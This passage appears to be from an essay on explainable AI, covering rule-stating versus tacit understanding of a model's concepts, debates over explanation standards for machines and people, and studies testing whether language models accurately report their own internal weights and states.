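In the first case, the chance that all three people are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216. The chance that all three pick the same wrong description is 0.004, so agreement is excellent evidence that they are right. In the last case, asking three people is no better than asking one.

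Learners of a machine's concept are probably closer to the last two cases. They share ideas about what a system for sorting bird photographs would look for, just as Nisbett and Wilson thought people shared ideas about what influences a choice. The photographs can also mislead all the learners in the same way, since most of the birds in A really are ducks and gulls.

A researcher can estimate how much of the learners' agreement comes from shared expectations by asking a separate group to guess how the model would sort the birds, without showing them any of its decisions. If most of that group also say "waterbirds", the learners' agreement is poor evidence that they learned this answer from the model. Agreement still has some use for a designer checking whether an explanation gives different people the same impression, but that impression may be false.

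### Reasons to ask for words

If a learner can state a rule, such as "A means water behind the bird", anyone can check it against thousands of photographs without the learner being present. The learner can also teach it to someone else in a few seconds. A person who scores well by recognising the right photographs by feel can only show someone else many examples, as the professional chick sexers' teachers did.

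People can also argue with a stated rule. Suppose a wildlife agency wants to use a model to count waterbirds. A biologist who hears from a learner that the model responds to water can object that it will miss ducks on land. The biologist would have nothing specific to object to if the learner only predicted the model's answers correctly.

The most important advantage of a rule, for someone deciding whether a model is safe to use, may be that it applies to cases nobody has seen yet. A reviewer who knows that the model relies on water can think of dry lake beds and flooded fields before seeing any photographs of them. Someone with only a feel for the model may predict its answers well once those photographs appear, but has no obvious way to think of such cases in advance.

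A philosophical argument also supports asking for an explanation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) describes a more traditional view in which understanding depends logically on explanation, and only true explanations can provide it. It notes that researchers have not agreed on whether this view suits explanations of AI. Even if it does, a person could understand a true explanation but be bad at repeating it.

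The grasp-ability test falls between asking people to state a rule and scoring how well they classify. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018), an explanation is good to the extent that it is reasonably accurate and its audience can answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. A researcher could ask, "Would the model still have answered A if this duck had been on grass?" People can answer that correctly without being able to state a general rule, and those who have only memorised the rule's wording may get it wrong.

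### Understanding without words

The philosopher Michael Polanyi made the classic argument against requiring people to put what they know into words. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example of this *tacit knowledge* is that people can pick out a familiar face from a vast number of others but usually cannot say how they recognise it. The title of Nisbett and Wilson's paper, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reverses his phrase.

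Polanyi considered the objection that witnesses can convey a face if the police give them pictures of noses, mouths and other features to choose from. He replied that the witnesses knew the face before they had any means of describing it, and that they still could not say how they matched the pictures to their memory. This suggests that someone learning a machine's concept may fail to state the rule because they lack suitable words or materials, and that a better method of asking could recover some of their knowledge.

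People can be too quick, though, to attribute a skill to tacit knowledge when they can't explain it. Biederman and Shiffrar fit most of what their novices needed for chick sexing on one sheet, after years in which people had said the skill was impossible to explain. A learner who scores 90% and says "I just know" may have tacit knowledge of the model's concept, or may be following the waterbird rule without noticing. Testing the learner on ducks on grass would help distinguish the two.

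Accounts that treat understanding as a set of abilities give another argument against requiring people to put a concept into words. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, 2023) distinguishes *enabledness*, knowing how to do or decide something, from *comprehension*, knowing that something is the case. Both come in degrees. In the invented example, the 24 people who only classify well have shown enabledness, and the eight who only state the rule have shown some comprehension.

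Such accounts allow that people who cannot state a rule may still understand it, but they do not give researchers a criterion for deciding who does. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) proposes that a person understands something if and only if they have one or several abilities related to understanding it. Of the 100 learners, 68 understand the model's concept if either classifying well or stating the rule is enough, but only 36 do if both are necessary.

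Baer and colleagues are more cautious. They count successful prediction as evidence of understanding but hold that no single ability captures all of it. That seems right, so researchers should say which ability they tested. Someone who watches for a model's mistakes needs to predict its decisions on unusual cases, but someone who must explain those decisions to a patient or a court also needs to describe the model's concept in words. It is fair for a test for that second job to fail people who can't do so.

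### Whether machines should explain themselves better than people do

Human decision makers often cannot explain their decisions either, which raises a similar question about what standard of explanation people should demand from machines. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics of opaque AI overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Judges give reasons for their decisions, but these reasons do not reveal the mental processes that led to the decisions. A judge who has already settled on a fair outcome may search the precedents for something to justify it.

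Zerilli and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between ways of explaining behaviour. We take the *intentional stance* when we explain that Mary stayed in on Saturday because she wanted to save money for a house. We would take the *design stance* if we described how the parts of her brain worked together. We accept intentional explanations from people, and Zerilli and colleagues think we should generally accept something similar from machines, such as an account of which factors influenced a decision and what would have changed it.

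In 2018 a committee of the UK House of Lords declared it unacceptable to use an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could generate a full explanation of its decisions, even if this delayed its use. Zerilli and colleagues worry that such standards would keep accurate systems out of the areas that could benefit most. According to Young (2022), Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues argue that people object more to opaque algorithms than to opaque human decisions because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

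In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill breaks the argument into two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent. Hill rejects the second premise, which does look like the weaker one, since people's inability to explain themselves is no reason to turn down a better explanation from a machine if we can get one.

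In 2022, two philosophers defended a double standard for machines and people with the example of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed and killed 189 people. From the intentional stance, the plane's control system "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. That description omits what engineers most needed to know, that the design relied heavily on one sensor and the sensor had failed. Engineers can inspect and change a machine's design far more easily than anyone can inspect or change a brain, so the philosophers think we have more responsibility for what machines do and should ask more of them.

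They also argue that some networks have no reasons that we could put into everyday terms. A network might recognise dogs by a complicated combination of pixel values that matches nothing we have a word for. Any everyday explanation would then be an approximation and might mislead.

The evidence about people is more mixed than Zerilli and colleagues suggest, since Morris and colleagues' participants reported the weights they used quite accurately. But the case for asking more of machines does not depend on people explaining themselves well. The argument about pixel values also applies to testing learners, because if no ordinary words fit a model's concept, a researcher who requires people to state it will fail everyone, however well they predict the model's decisions.

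### Language models' reports about themselves

Researchers now compare stated and fitted weights for language models too. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to make choices for 100 characters, such as picking a flat for Macbeth. Each character had random weights for five attributes, which the training examples never stated. In separate conversations, the models reported weights that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with those fitted to their choices. After training on examples of correct reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The models could not have relied on common sense, because the weights were random and the original models' reports were almost unrelated to the fitted weights (0.10 and −0.01). But Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that learning to make the choices may also have taught the models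 what to report, without introspection. Another study, described in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), tested whether models could report their temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is. A different model that saw the same prompt and text could infer the setting just as accurately, so these self-reports were not evidence of introspection.

With a model, researchers can also examine and alter the internal state that a report describes, which they cannot do precisely with a person. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the training with an open model. At an early stage, its choices followed the intended weights well (0.82), but its reports hardly matched its choices (0.25). Later the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report. In models with accurate reports, the same internal components were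 more likely to affect both the choices and the reports. This pattern separated groups of models but not every individual model, and Atkinson and colleagues note that a model might still be a "correct confabulator". Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained models to report single internal values. The reports were accurate at first, but when the researchers replaced the values, many reports did not change to match. Training on altered values largely fixed this. A report that does respond to an alteration can still be ambiguous. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, asked four models whether someone had tampered with their internal states, and the models often reported tampering when the researchers had only written an unusual prompt.
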